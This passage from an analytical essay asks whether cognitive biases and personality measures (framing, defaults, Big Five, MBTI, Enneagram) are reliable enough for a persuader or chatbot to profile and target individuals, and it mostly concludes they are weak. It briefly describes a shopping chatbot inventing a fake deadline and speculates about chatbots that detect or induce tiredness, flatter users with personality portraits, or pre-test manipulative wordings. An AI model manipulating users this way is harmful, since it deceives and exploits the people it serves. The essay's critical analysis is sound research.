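| Foot-in-the-door | Fair | 76% against 17% in the classic study | Nearly half of the early follow-ups found nothing or the reverse |
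| Decoy effect | Mixed | 11 successes in 91 attempts | Needs options that people compare as numbers |
| Identifiable victim | Weak | Correlation of 0.05 | The best-known experiment failed to replicate |
| Social priming | Very weak | d of 0.03 and −0.02 | Most large replications find little or nothing |

The argument's first premise, that some biases reliably shift choices, therefore holds for the biases in the upper part of the table. It holds best for defaults, which depend on the design of a form or screen and require no skill at persuasion. For effects that work through words alone, the large field experiments suggest that one or two people in a hundred change their choices.

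### Are these biases errors?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued since the early 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible responses to information that the experimenters overlooked. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he accuses the field of seeing errors where there are none. For example, the framings "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" are logically equivalent, but speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that people are more likely to call a glass half full if it used to be empty than if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half full" can therefore infer that the glass was probably empty before, and a patient who hears "90 live" can infer that the doctor thinks well of the operation. A default can similarly hint at what the employer recommends.

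One effect in Many Labs 1 fits this view. People are more likely to report watching over 2.5 hours of television a day when the top answer option is "more than 4.5 hours" than when it is "more than 2.5 hours" (d = 0.49). They seem to assume, reasonably, that whoever wrote the question knew what a normal amount was.

David Mandel (2014) argued that the two versions of the disease problem aren't logically equivalent, because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". When he changed the wording to "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) removed the ambiguity in a different way and still found the effect, so the ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain it. Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996 that clearer formats, such as frequencies instead of probabilities, reduce some errors but don't eliminate them.

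Random anchors are harder for Gigerenzer's side to explain. Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight months, and those who rolled a 3 proposed about five. The groups were small, but the dice carried no information about the case, even implied, so at least some anchoring is a mistake.

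For most of the other effects, Gigerenzer's side may well be right that people are following sensible rules of thumb, but this protects them less than one might expect. A rule of thumb can be sensible because the signals it relies on are usually accurate. Low stock usually does mean that other people wanted the product, a claim people hear repeatedly is more often true than false, and an employer's default is often decent advice. But a persuader who controls the signal can fake it, as the shopping chatbot did when it invented a deadline, and people who follow the rule are then misled. Better reasoning would have helped that customer only if it included a reason to distrust the shop.

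## Whether a person's susceptibility can be measured

A bias that shifts the average choice may affect everyone a little, or a few people a lot and the rest not at all. Knowing whom to target helps a persuader only in the second case. The argument's second premise, that people differ measurably in what sways them, therefore depends on how well tests can measure each person's susceptibility.

### The reliability paradox

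The most dependable experimental effects tend to produce poor individual scores. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace this to two meanings of the word "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it turns up whenever they run the study. Researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time. They calculate the second kind as a fraction:

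reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + random error + variance between sessions)

A measure's reliability is the fraction of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in its scores that comes from differences between people, so it rises when people differ more. In a test of whether an effect exists at all, those differences are noise, because the average effect is easier to estimate precisely when everyone reacts alike.

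Suppose a frame raises people's ratings of an operation by 10 points on average, and each person's measured effect misses their true effect by about 2 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, nearly everyone's rating rises by 8 to 12 points and the experiment replicates easily, but the reliability of the individual measurements is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the average is harder to estimate precisely, but the reliability is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8.

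Hedge and colleagues gave students seven standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and almost everyone slows down. Every laboratory in one large replication project found this effect, yet the reliability of the students' slowdown scores was only 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another. In the Navon task, people see large letters built out of small ones and recognise the large letter faster than the small ones. That effect was also robust, but the reliability of the students' scores was zero. The students weren't erratic, since their scores on an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91.

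Better test design can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified tasks that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. Bias tests have a further difficulty because a framing experiment usually shows each person only one version, so researchers can't tell how that person would have answered the other. To score an individual, they have to show both versions, which weakens the effect.

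### What noise does to a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how unreliable measures weaken a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose that susceptibility to framing has a true correlation of 0.5 with how much people overspend on cleverly worded offers. If the framing test has a reliability of 0.4 and the spending record 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.28, which is 0.5 times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a persuader targeted the half of people with the highest test scores, about 59 in 100 of those targeted would belong to the more responsive half. Perfect measures would raise that to 67, and choosing people at random would give 50.

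A weak correlation can therefore mean a weak connection or unreliable tests. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of the ability to hold back a response, and correcting for the tests' unreliability raised it to 0.90. They warn against treating corrected figures as findings, because the reliabilities used in the correction are themselves estimates.

Repeating a test reduces the noise in the measurement. If one test has a reliability of 0.4, averaging four comparable tests raises it to 0.73. A psychologist may get an hour with a volunteer, while a chatbot that someone uses every day could collect far more evidence. But the extra conversations help only if each one tests the same weakness and the person doesn't learn from the earlier ones.

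### Scores for single biases

The best-known set of tests is the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published in 2007. Its seven tasks measure, among other things, resistance to framing, resistance to sunk costs and how accurately people judge their own knowledge. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reports that the tasks' internal consistency (how well the questions in a test agree with one another) ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, and that the correlation between scores on two occasions was around 0.50. The scores do measure something real, since they predicted how many bad events typical of poor decisions people reported in their own lives.

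In Berthet's own experiments, the reliability of a bias test depended heavily on its design. A framing test with four problems had an internal consistency of 0.15. A later test had eight problems and used different stories for the gain and loss versions (a runaway car in one, a derailing train in the other) so that people would be less likely to notice the match. Its internal consistency was 0.74. The sunk cost test was never reliable. It asked, for example, whether people would finish a good dessert after realising they were full. The average answer was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means ignoring the sunk cost, so the bias was common. But the internal consistency was 0.08, which means that a person's answer to one scenario barely predicted their answer to another.

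Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. The table gives the review's reliability figures for some of the biases most useful to a persuader and for two others.

| Bias | Internal consistency | Correlation between two occasions |
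|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Framing | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.58 |
| Sunk cost | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Status quo bias | No estimate | No estimate |
| Loss aversion | No estimate | No estimate |

Across the biases, most of the internal consistency figures exceeded 0.70, the usual minimum for research. Berthet and de Gardelle take this as evidence that researchers can turn robust experimental effects into reliable individual measures, though they acknowledge that publication bias may have inflated the figures. Their table shows how this could happen, since it includes the 0.74 from Berthet's improved framing test but not the 0.15 from the first attempt. The review also found no estimate of how reliably anyone can tell who will stick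 with a default, although the default effect has some of the strongest evidence of any bias.

### Little sign of general gullibility

In two studies of students, susceptibility to one bias was at most a weak predictor of susceptibility to others, which suggests that a system couldn't rely on a single score for each person. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 students on seven biases. All the tests except the one for hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70, yet the correlations between biases were below 0.20. Measurement noise can't explain such low correlations, because correcting a correlation of 0.20 for two reliabilities of 0.7 raises it to only 0.29. Berthet found similar results among 157 students, with no correlation above 0.22.

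Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, argues that we should expect this because different biases arise in different environments. Even a single bias may combine several separate tendencies. *On a generality of confirmation bias* used nine measures of the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and found that searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it were relatively independent. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people surveys covering 13 biases and found that the items correlated weakly with one another.

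Some researchers still defend a common factor, a kind of general decision-making competence. Many of these samples also consist of students of similar age and schooling, and narrow samples lower correlations. A study that included people with dementia might find more overlap. But for most adults, a persuader who learns that someone is easily anchored still knows very little about whether framing will work on them. The second premise therefore holds, at best, for each bias separately. A useful profile would need a separate measurement for each bias, and most of these measurements would be noisy.

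### Asking people how persuadable they are

Questionnaires are cheaper than bias tests. One scale has 26 items on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocity, commitment, liking, scarcity, consensus and authority. *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* gives sample items, such as whether a person would enjoy being the last one able to buy something. The answers show how people see themselves, which may differ from how they act in a shop.

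Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built a broader scale of 54 items covering ten characteristics, such as self-control, sensation seeking and openness to social pressure. They gave it to about 6,600 people recruited through the BBC Future website, along with questions about ten common scams. The full scale had a reliability of 0.82. It correlated at 0.25 with how believable people had found the scams, and at only 0.27 after correcting for noise in the scale. The scale explained about 5% of the variation. Even that may overstate how well it predicts, because people reported past scams and their own character in the same sitting, and someone who has just recalled being cheated may describe themselves as more impulsive.

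Past behavior was more informative than subscale scores. People who had replied to a scammer had nearly 12 times the odds of losing something, while each additional point on any of the ten subscales raised the odds by at most 8%. Part of that gap is expected, since it is hard to lose money to a scammer without replying. But the gap is also consistent with fraudsters buying lists of previous victims.

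One of the ten subscales measures need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed the standard scale in 1982, but not to measure gullibility. In their theory, people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of an argument, while others respond more to cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. The scale might therefore help a persuader choose a method, but it is a poor predictor of who will fall for biases. In the study by Teovanović and colleagues, its correlations with biases were below 0.25.

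### Predicting choices in a chatbot conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether a language model could make such predictions from a conversation. A chatbot put one of six decision problems to each of 1,648 people. Three involved framing:

- a rescue plan for 100 people trapped in a tunnel, described in lives saved or lives lost
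- two restaurants, with the distance given in miles or minutes
- a trip by car or public transport, with or without a note about emissions

The other three tested status quo bias by presenting one option as the current arrangement. They concerned a road safety budget, an inherited investment and an academic job.

Before the problem, half the participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The other half had to compare options described in terms of one another (such as a third artist who plays as many shows as the second for half the first one's pay) and remember the details. This second group found its task much more mentally demanding (d = 0.85 in the framing experiment and 1.08 in the status quo experiment).

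Pilli and Nallur report effects as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. An h of 0.2 is roughly the difference between 45% and 55%, and an h of 0.73 is roughly the difference between 32% and 68%.

| Problem | h after easy questions | h after demanding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue (framing) | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Restaurants (framing) | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Car or public transport (framing) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
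| Safety budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Academic job (status quo) | 0.46 | 0.58 |

In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, status quo bias appeared clearly in two of the three problems, regardless of what preceded them. They conclude that mental load significantly strengthened framing in the tunnel and transport problems, but that conclusion is shaky. Their confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of about 44 people, and one excludes zero even though the reported p-value for that effect is 0.158. With the usual formula, neither increase is statistically significant (p is about 0.08 for the tunnel problem and 0.26 for the transport problem). The pattern is suggestive, but a larger experiment is needed to test it.

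Next, several language models predicted each person's choice from their demographic details and the conversation up to the problem. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that matched the human results best overall, ranged from 48% on the restaurant problem to 76% on the investment problem, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pilli and Nallur's best result shows how little these accuracy figures reveal about individuals. In one version of the transport problem, GPT-4.1 was right 14% of the time when it saw only the problem and 86% when it also had the demographic details and the conversation. It predicted public transport for all 44 people in the first case and the car for all 44 in the second, and 38 of them chose the car. With the extra information, the model predicted better what people in general would do, but it did not distinguish between individuals. Accuracy hardly changed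 when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text.

Predicting a person's choice is also different from predicting their susceptibility. Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so nobody knows which of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. Somebody who always drives will pick the car under either wording, so a model could predict that choice correctly even though the wording has no effect. Pilli and Nallur write that language models can infer a person's susceptibility from conversation and demographic cues, but their experiment did not measure any individual's susceptibility. Newer models with months of somebody's real conversations might make better predictions than GPT-4.1 did with a few answers about music.

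The models were more useful for predicting groups. When told only that it was a participant in a study, GPT-4.1 matched the human results in 9 of 12 cases on whether a bias appeared, but it greatly exaggerated some effects. For the tunnel problem after easy questions, the effect size (h) was 1.77 for GPT-4.1 and 0.21 for people. A persuader could use such simulations to screen wordings before trying them on people, without needing anyone's profile.

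### Passing states

Some of the instability in bias scores may come from real changes in people. In one set of tests that Berthet and de Gardelle list, the framing questions agreed well with one another within a sitting (0.76 and 0.85), but scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.45. Random error alone would have made the questions disagree within a sitting too. Something about the person that day, such as tiredness or distraction, may have affected all the answers together, though remembering the first test could also have changed people's answers on the second. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which draws on more than 250 people tested over several days, concludes that stable, trait-like scores may require more than one session.

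In a survey by Modic and colleagues, 42% of people had replied to at least one of ten types of scam in the previous three years. This also suggests that ordinary people have lapses, more than that a small group is gullible. Modic and colleagues cite earlier work that treats falling for a scam as a momentary failure of judgment with no direct link to intelligence.

A passing state could be easier to exploit than a lasting disposition because the persuader doesn't need the person's history. A chatbot might detect that someone is typing at three in the morning and making more mistakes than usual. It could also produce the state, as the demanding questions about artists did, and then make its offer.

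The argument's weak point is its assumption that tired people are easier to sway. Pilli and Nallur's results don't settle this for framing, and they show no effect of cognitive load on status quo bias. A related theory holds that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. In 2016, 23 laboratories led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis tested this on 2,141 people and found an effect close to zero (d = 0.04). Those experiments used short tasks and didn't involve persuasion, so they provide little evidence about how easily someone who has been awake for twenty hours can be swayed. If exhaustion does make people easier to persuade, a system that can keep them talking could exploit it in almost anyone, and the second premise would matter less.

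## Personality traits and personality types

Personality questionnaires give more stable scores than tests of cognitive bias, and each score summarises a wide range of behaviour. They are therefore a sensible starting point for a persuader looking for lasting differences between people. Some questionnaires score people on continuous traits, while others sort them into distinct categories called types.

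### Where the Big Five came from

The standard trait model, the Big Five, grew out of a list of nearly 18,000 English words that describe people, which Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled from a dictionary in 1936. They assumed that any difference that matters in daily life will have acquired a name. Raymond Cattell reduced the list to a few dozen clusters. Researchers then asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on such words, and looked at which ratings went together. For example, people who call a friend talkative usually also call that friend outgoing and energetic. Factor analysis, a statistical method, searches for a small number of underlying dimensions that could produce such a pattern. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five in US Air Force data in 1961, and Lewis Goldberg later named them the Big Five. Researchers also drew on existing questionnaires, which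 led to the Five-Factor Model. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* describes the two models as more alike than different.

Researchers arrived at five traits by studying how people describe one another, not from a theory of the mind. Allport himself doubted that such findings describe individuals. He thought traits found by factor analysis apply only to an abstract average person, a view that *If Gordon Allport was right, the Likert-type personality scales must be very poor descriptors of personality* defends. A high extraversion score means that someone reports more sociable behaviour than most people, but it doesn't show that all of that behaviour has the same cause.

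Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones averaged 848 retest correlations and 1,359 estimates of internal consistency in *Measurement error in big five factors personality assessment* (2000):

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Correlation between two occasions | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, hard-working | 0.72 | 0.78 |
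| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, cooperative | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Scores on tests of susceptibility to framing correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 between two occasions. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) estimated that personality trait scores taken almost seven years apart correlate at 0.64 around age 30 and at about 0.74 between 50 and 70, so an adult's personality profile goes out of date slowly.

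### What the Big Five predicts, and where

In 2019 Christopher Soto, a psychologist at Colby College, retested 78 published links between Big Five traits and life outcomes, typically with about 1,500 people per test. The expected link appeared in 87% of the tests, with effects about 77% as strong as the originals. Many Labs 2, by comparison, reproduced only about half of the findings it tested. Soto (2020) then found that most of the links held across gender, age and ethnicity, though many shrank once he allowed for the overlap between traits.

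Soto relied on people's own reports of how their lives were going. As he acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *New replicability project bolsters research correlating personality traits and life outcomes*, the effects tended to be larger where the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report. Some of these links may therefore reflect only a match between how people describe their personalities and how they describe their lives.

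A link can also replicate well and still be weak. *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?* (Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka, 2024) used Big Five scores to predict about 40 outcomes for 559 Americans, including how much they exercised and whether they had many close friends. The predictions correlated with the actual outcomes at about 0.23. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people predicted to be in the upper half for an outcome are actually there.

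The Big Five fits less well outside rich countries. Rachid Laajaj and colleagues (2019) analysed face-to-face surveys of almost 95,000 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that the standard questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. One reason is that some respondents agree with nearly every statement, including pairs that contradict each other. The five factors appeared much more clearly among people from the same countries who had answered online. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* suggests that online respondents may be better able to give coherent answers. It also cites a 19-country study in which a short Big Five test was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. Chatbot users are already online, so the problem may be smaller for a system that profiles its own users.

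Less is known about children and adolescents. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* covers 24 articles, only one of which checked stability by giving participants the same questionnaire twice.

### HEXACO and the Dark Triad

When researchers repeated the dictionary exercise in more languages, a sixth dimension kept appearing. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee called it honesty-humility and built the HEXACO model around it. Low scorers flatter people to get what they want, bend rules and feel entitled to more than others. *Meta-analytic investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory* found fairly high reliability for every version of the questionnaire and close agreement between people's scores and others' ratings of them.

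The Dark Triad, which Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named in 2002, consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (cold, calculating use of other people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). These traits may mostly be new names for existing personality dimensions. For example, *On “New” Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019) describes narcissism as a combination of high extraversion and low agreeableness. Honesty-humility and the Dark Triad are more useful for identifying people who manipulate others than people who are easy to manipulate, although narcissists' desire for admiration makes them susceptible to flattery.

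### The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is far more popular than any of these with the general public. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers, neither of them a psychologist, based it on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and produced the first version in 1943. It sorts people by four preferences:

- extraversion or introversion (E or I), meaning whether they draw energy from the outside world or from their own thoughts
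- sensing or intuition (S or N), meaning whether they trust concrete facts or look for patterns and possibilities
- thinking or feeling (T or F), meaning whether they decide by logic or by the effect on people
- judging or perceiving (J or P), meaning whether they like matters settled or left open

One letter from each pair makes a type, such as INFJ, and there are 16 types in all.

The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, says employers should not use it for hiring. The questions are not designed to hide what they measure, so an applicant could easily answer to get whatever type the employer seemed to want. The company recommends the test for self-knowledge and teamwork, and for learning to communicate "more persuasively" with people of other types.

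The publisher's side has a reasonable case that the Myers-Briggs test is reliable. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* reports correlations between 0.81 and 0.86 on the four scales when 1,721 adults took the test twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart. Those figures are higher than the averages for the Big Five. The foundation attributes most of the criticism of the test to a dispute between type theorists, who sort people into one of two categories on each scale, and trait theorists, who measure how far along the scale each person falls.

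Part of that dispute is factual, and the evidence favours the trait theorists. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, compared MBTI and Big Five scores for 468 adults aged 19 to 93. They found four fairly independent dimensions and no sign of distinct types. The E–I scale correlated at about 0.7 with Big Five extraversion, and the S–N scale at about 0.7 with openness. The T–F scale correlated with agreeableness and the J–P scale with conscientiousness, both at a little under 0.5. So the MBTI does measure something real, but it has no scale for neuroticism, which would be the most useful trait to know for anyone planning to frighten people.

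Ferretti and colleagues found that Big Five scores predicted life outcomes about twice as accurately as four-letter MBTI-style types did. Removing neuroticism reduced the Big Five's accuracy by 22%. Using continuous scores on the four MBTI-style scales, instead of sorting people into types, closed much of the gap with the Big Five, but adding those scores to the Big Five did not improve its predictions. The researchers wrote their own version of the test because the official one is proprietary, and the official test might predict somewhat better.

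### What it costs to cut a scale in two

Most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so splitting the scale there into two types separates people who hardly differ. Many of them will be assigned the other type if they retake the test, and how many depends on the retest correlation, r.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and the cut is at the median. In standardised units, the second score is a mixture of the first score and fresh noise:

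second score = r × first score + √(1 − r²) × noise

Now plot each person as a point, with the first score on the horizontal axis and the noise on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is round, so equal angles around the centre contain equal shares of people. Everyone above the median on the first test lies to the right of a vertical line through the centre. Everyone above it on the second test lies on one side of another line through the centre, tilted away from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The people who change letters are those in the two opposite wedges between the lines. At r = 0.8 the angle is 36.9 degrees, so the wedges contain 36.9/180 of the people, or about 20%. In general:

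chance of the same letter twice = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the four scales are independent, raising this to the fourth power gives the chance of getting the same four letters.

| Retest correlation | Same letter on one scale | Same four letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 65% |

The foundation's own correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 imply that between 41% and 47% of people would keep all four letters, and the rest would get a different type within about three months. Team Technology's *Myers Briggs Criticisms* repeats a similar observation by the psychologist David Pittenger, that as many as 50% of people change type after five weeks. The calculation is approximate because the real scales are not perfectly independent, and letters are more stable if the cutoff is away from the median.

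People who change type mostly change by one letter. At r = 0.8, about 81% of people keep at least three of their four letters. Changes are also more likely near the median: someone exactly on it has an even chance of switching letters, while someone one standard deviation above it has a 9% chance. Team Technology, which defends the MBTI, suggests treating the types as the closest reference points rather than as boxes. That is good advice, but following it more or less means going back to a continuous scale.

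Replacing a trait score with a type letter loses information even in a single test, because a person at the 51st percentile gets the same letter as a person at the 99th. If the scores are bell-shaped, the replacement lowers their correlation with any other measure by about 20%, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. A researcher loses about as much precision this way as by discarding a third of the participants.

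### DISC and the Enneagram

DISC is based on four styles of behaviour that William Moulton Marston described in 1928. Modern versions call them dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Several firms sell DISC tests, often to sales teams, who learn to guess a customer's style, such as a brisk D or a cautious C, and adjust their pitch to it. Wiley, which publishes Everything DiSC, reports retest correlations above 0.8. The evidence for validity is weaker. Independent research is sparse, and the styles look like blends of traits that the Big Five already measures. Dominance, for example, resembles assertiveness combined with low agreeableness.

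The Enneagram has nine types, each with a core desire and a core fear. Type Two, the Helper, needs to be needed and fears being unloved, while Type Six, the Loyalist, fears being without support and guidance. The system has no single owner or agreed theory. Advocates value it because it tries to uncover people's motives, and *The Enneagram* (2020), a primer for psychiatry residents, suggests using it in diagnosis and psychotherapy.

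*The Enneagram* (Hook, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on 104 samples. Only about half of that research was published, and nine of the studies appeared in mainstream journals of psychology or related fields. Some results are respectable. Retest correlations for the most widely used questionnaire ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. The types also relate to the Big Five in sensible ways. Type One, the principled Reformer, was associated with higher conscientiousness in all nine studies that tested for it, and Type Six with higher neuroticism in eight of the nine.

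Assigning a person to one of the nine types works much less well. When people took both of the leading questionnaires, 42% got the same type on each. That is well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing, but poor for a system meant to identify someone's deepest motives. In another study, fewer than half of the participants scored clearly higher on one type than on all the others. Interviewers who judged people's types hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Factor analyses usually found fewer than nine dimensions, and nobody had used clustering methods to test whether people fall into nine groups.

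The more elaborate parts of Enneagram theory have less support. Enneagram teachers say that people take on features of the neighbouring types, known as wings. But when participants arranged the type descriptions by similarity, they put neighbours together no more often than chance. Teachers also say that under stress, people of each type become more like one particular other type, but in two studies, anxious people did not show the predicted pattern.

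Even so, Ferretti and colleagues found that the Enneagram predicted life outcomes better than the four MBTI-style letters, though less well than the Big Five. It may have predicted better than the letters because some of its nine types capture neuroticism, which the letters miss.

### Do personality types exist?

Personality types could exist even if these systems are bad at finding them. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, developed taxometric methods to test whether people fall into distinct types or differ only by degree. For example, a table might list people's height, voice pitch and facial hair, but not their sex. Pitch and facial hair are only weakly related among the shortest people, who are nearly all women, and among the tallest, who are nearly all men. They are strongly related among people of medium height, because that group includes both sexes and the men tend to have both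 deeper voices and more facial hair. A correlation that peaks in the middle of the range suggests two hidden categories, since there is usually no such peak when people differ only by degree.

Early researchers judged the peaks by eye, but skewed questionnaire scores can produce false peaks. Later researchers simulated one data set with categories and another without, then measured which one the real data resembled more. For personality, 60 of the 92 findings made without this comparison favoured types, while only 4 of the 102 made with it did, and two of those four concerned sexual orientation. None of the 102 tested the Myers-Briggs preferences, so the evidence against those types is less direct.

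Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, pooled 317 findings that compared dimensions with categories, this time including mental disorders. Findings favouring dimensions outnumbered those favouring categories by five to one. Six conditions remained plausible categories, including autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling. A casino looking for problem gamblers may therefore be looking for a real category of people, unlike a salesperson looking for "thinkers".

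Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) made the most ambitious recent case for types in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types across four large data sets*. They took Big Five scores from more than 1.5 million people and fitted a mixture model, which describes a distribution as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and found 13. Such models often find clusters that aren't there, so the team compared the density of people at each cluster's centre with the density in scrambled data, where the traits were unrelated. Four clusters passed this test. Northwestern University's *Are you average, reserved, self-centered or a role model?* names the four types in its title and presents them as a challenge to existing paradigms in psychology.

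The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. All four centres lie within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait. The role models, for instance, average 0.78 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness and 0.70 below it in neuroticism. Ones and Wiernik point out that traits correlate somewhat, so some combinations are bound to be more common than others. They prefer to call the clusters "lumps in the batter", a phrase from William Revelle, one of the original researchers.

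Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the data sets and found that only 42% of people belonged to exactly one of the four types. Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour* reports that they advised practitioners to keep using dimensions. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted the 42% figure in their reply and agreed "fully and wholeheartedly" that nobody should use typologies in applied settings. They suggested a stricter membership rule, under which only 5% of people would belong to any type.

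Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic doubt in a commentary on the original paper. When they applied the same procedure to artificial data with a single lopsided hump and no clusters, the procedure identified three clusters as meaningful, because a mixture model needs several bell-shaped clouds to imitate one lopsided shape. In *Reply to Katahira et al.* (2019), a response to an earlier version of the commentary, Gerlach and colleagues conceded that this can happen but argued that lopsidedness alone could not explain how many people they had found in the regions around their types. The reply doesn't rule out the problem that Katahira and colleagues describe, because that problem requires lopsided scores and related traits together, and the reply's comparison data treated the traits as unrelated.

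Gerlach and colleagues rightly point out, though, that single trait scores are also imprecise. At a reliability of 0.8, a person with an exactly average neuroticism score differs by a statistically significant amount from only 40% of other respondents.

Researchers still sort people, including AI users, into personality types. *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence on generative AI* (2026) divides 502 users into three types, but 73.5% of them belong to the "well-adjusted type", so the types do little to distinguish most users from one another.

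### Why a poor model can still serve a persuader

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment in which he gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a report that each believed was written for them. All the reports were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. The report said, for example, that the student wanted to be liked by other people, tended to be self-critical and had much unused ability. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Later studies found that people accept such descriptions most readily when they are flattering and seem personal.

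The Forer effect undermines the popular argument for type systems that people recognise themselves in the results. Recognition is good evidence only if the same people would reject a wrong description. One Enneagram test comes closer to checking this by having people choose among nine paragraphs. Their choices agreed moderately well with the types they later settled on (kappa = 0.53).

A persuader may care more about whether people like a description than whether it is accurate. Ferretti and colleagues showed 236 people reports on their personality under several systems. Participants felt better about themselves after reading the MBTI-style report than after the Big Five report, although the MBTI-style types had predicted less. The researchers attributed the difference to wording, since "thinking" sounds better than "low agreeableness". The Myers-Briggs Company lists its test's positive view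 of all personalities as a benefit because this avoids defensiveness.

Many people also share their type, such as INFJ, on dating profiles or with a chatbot when asking for career advice, though few would share a neuroticism percentile. The letters give some information about a person's traits. If the E–I scale correlates with extraversion at 0.7, about 75% of people who correctly report an E are in the more extraverted half of the population. People sometimes misremember their type, which adds some error. Among 118 people who said they knew their type, the test that Ferretti and colleagues wrote agreed with 72% of the individual letters and 32% of the full types.

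People who announce their type also reveal how they see themselves, and a persuader can use that self-image even if it is wrong. Someone who identifies as a Loyalist, for example, has more or less said that they worry about being left without support. A chatbot could also supply the self-image by asking a few questions and writing a warm portrait that makes the user feel understood. These studies don't show whether this would make people easier to persuade, because they measured how people felt about their reports, not how the reports influenced what they did.

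### Values and motives

Traits describe how people usually behave, values describe what they think is important, and motives describe what they are trying to get or avoid. The distinction matters in persuasion because two equally agreeable and conscientious people can disagree completely about abortion or immigration. An argument about tradition may appeal to one of them but not the other.

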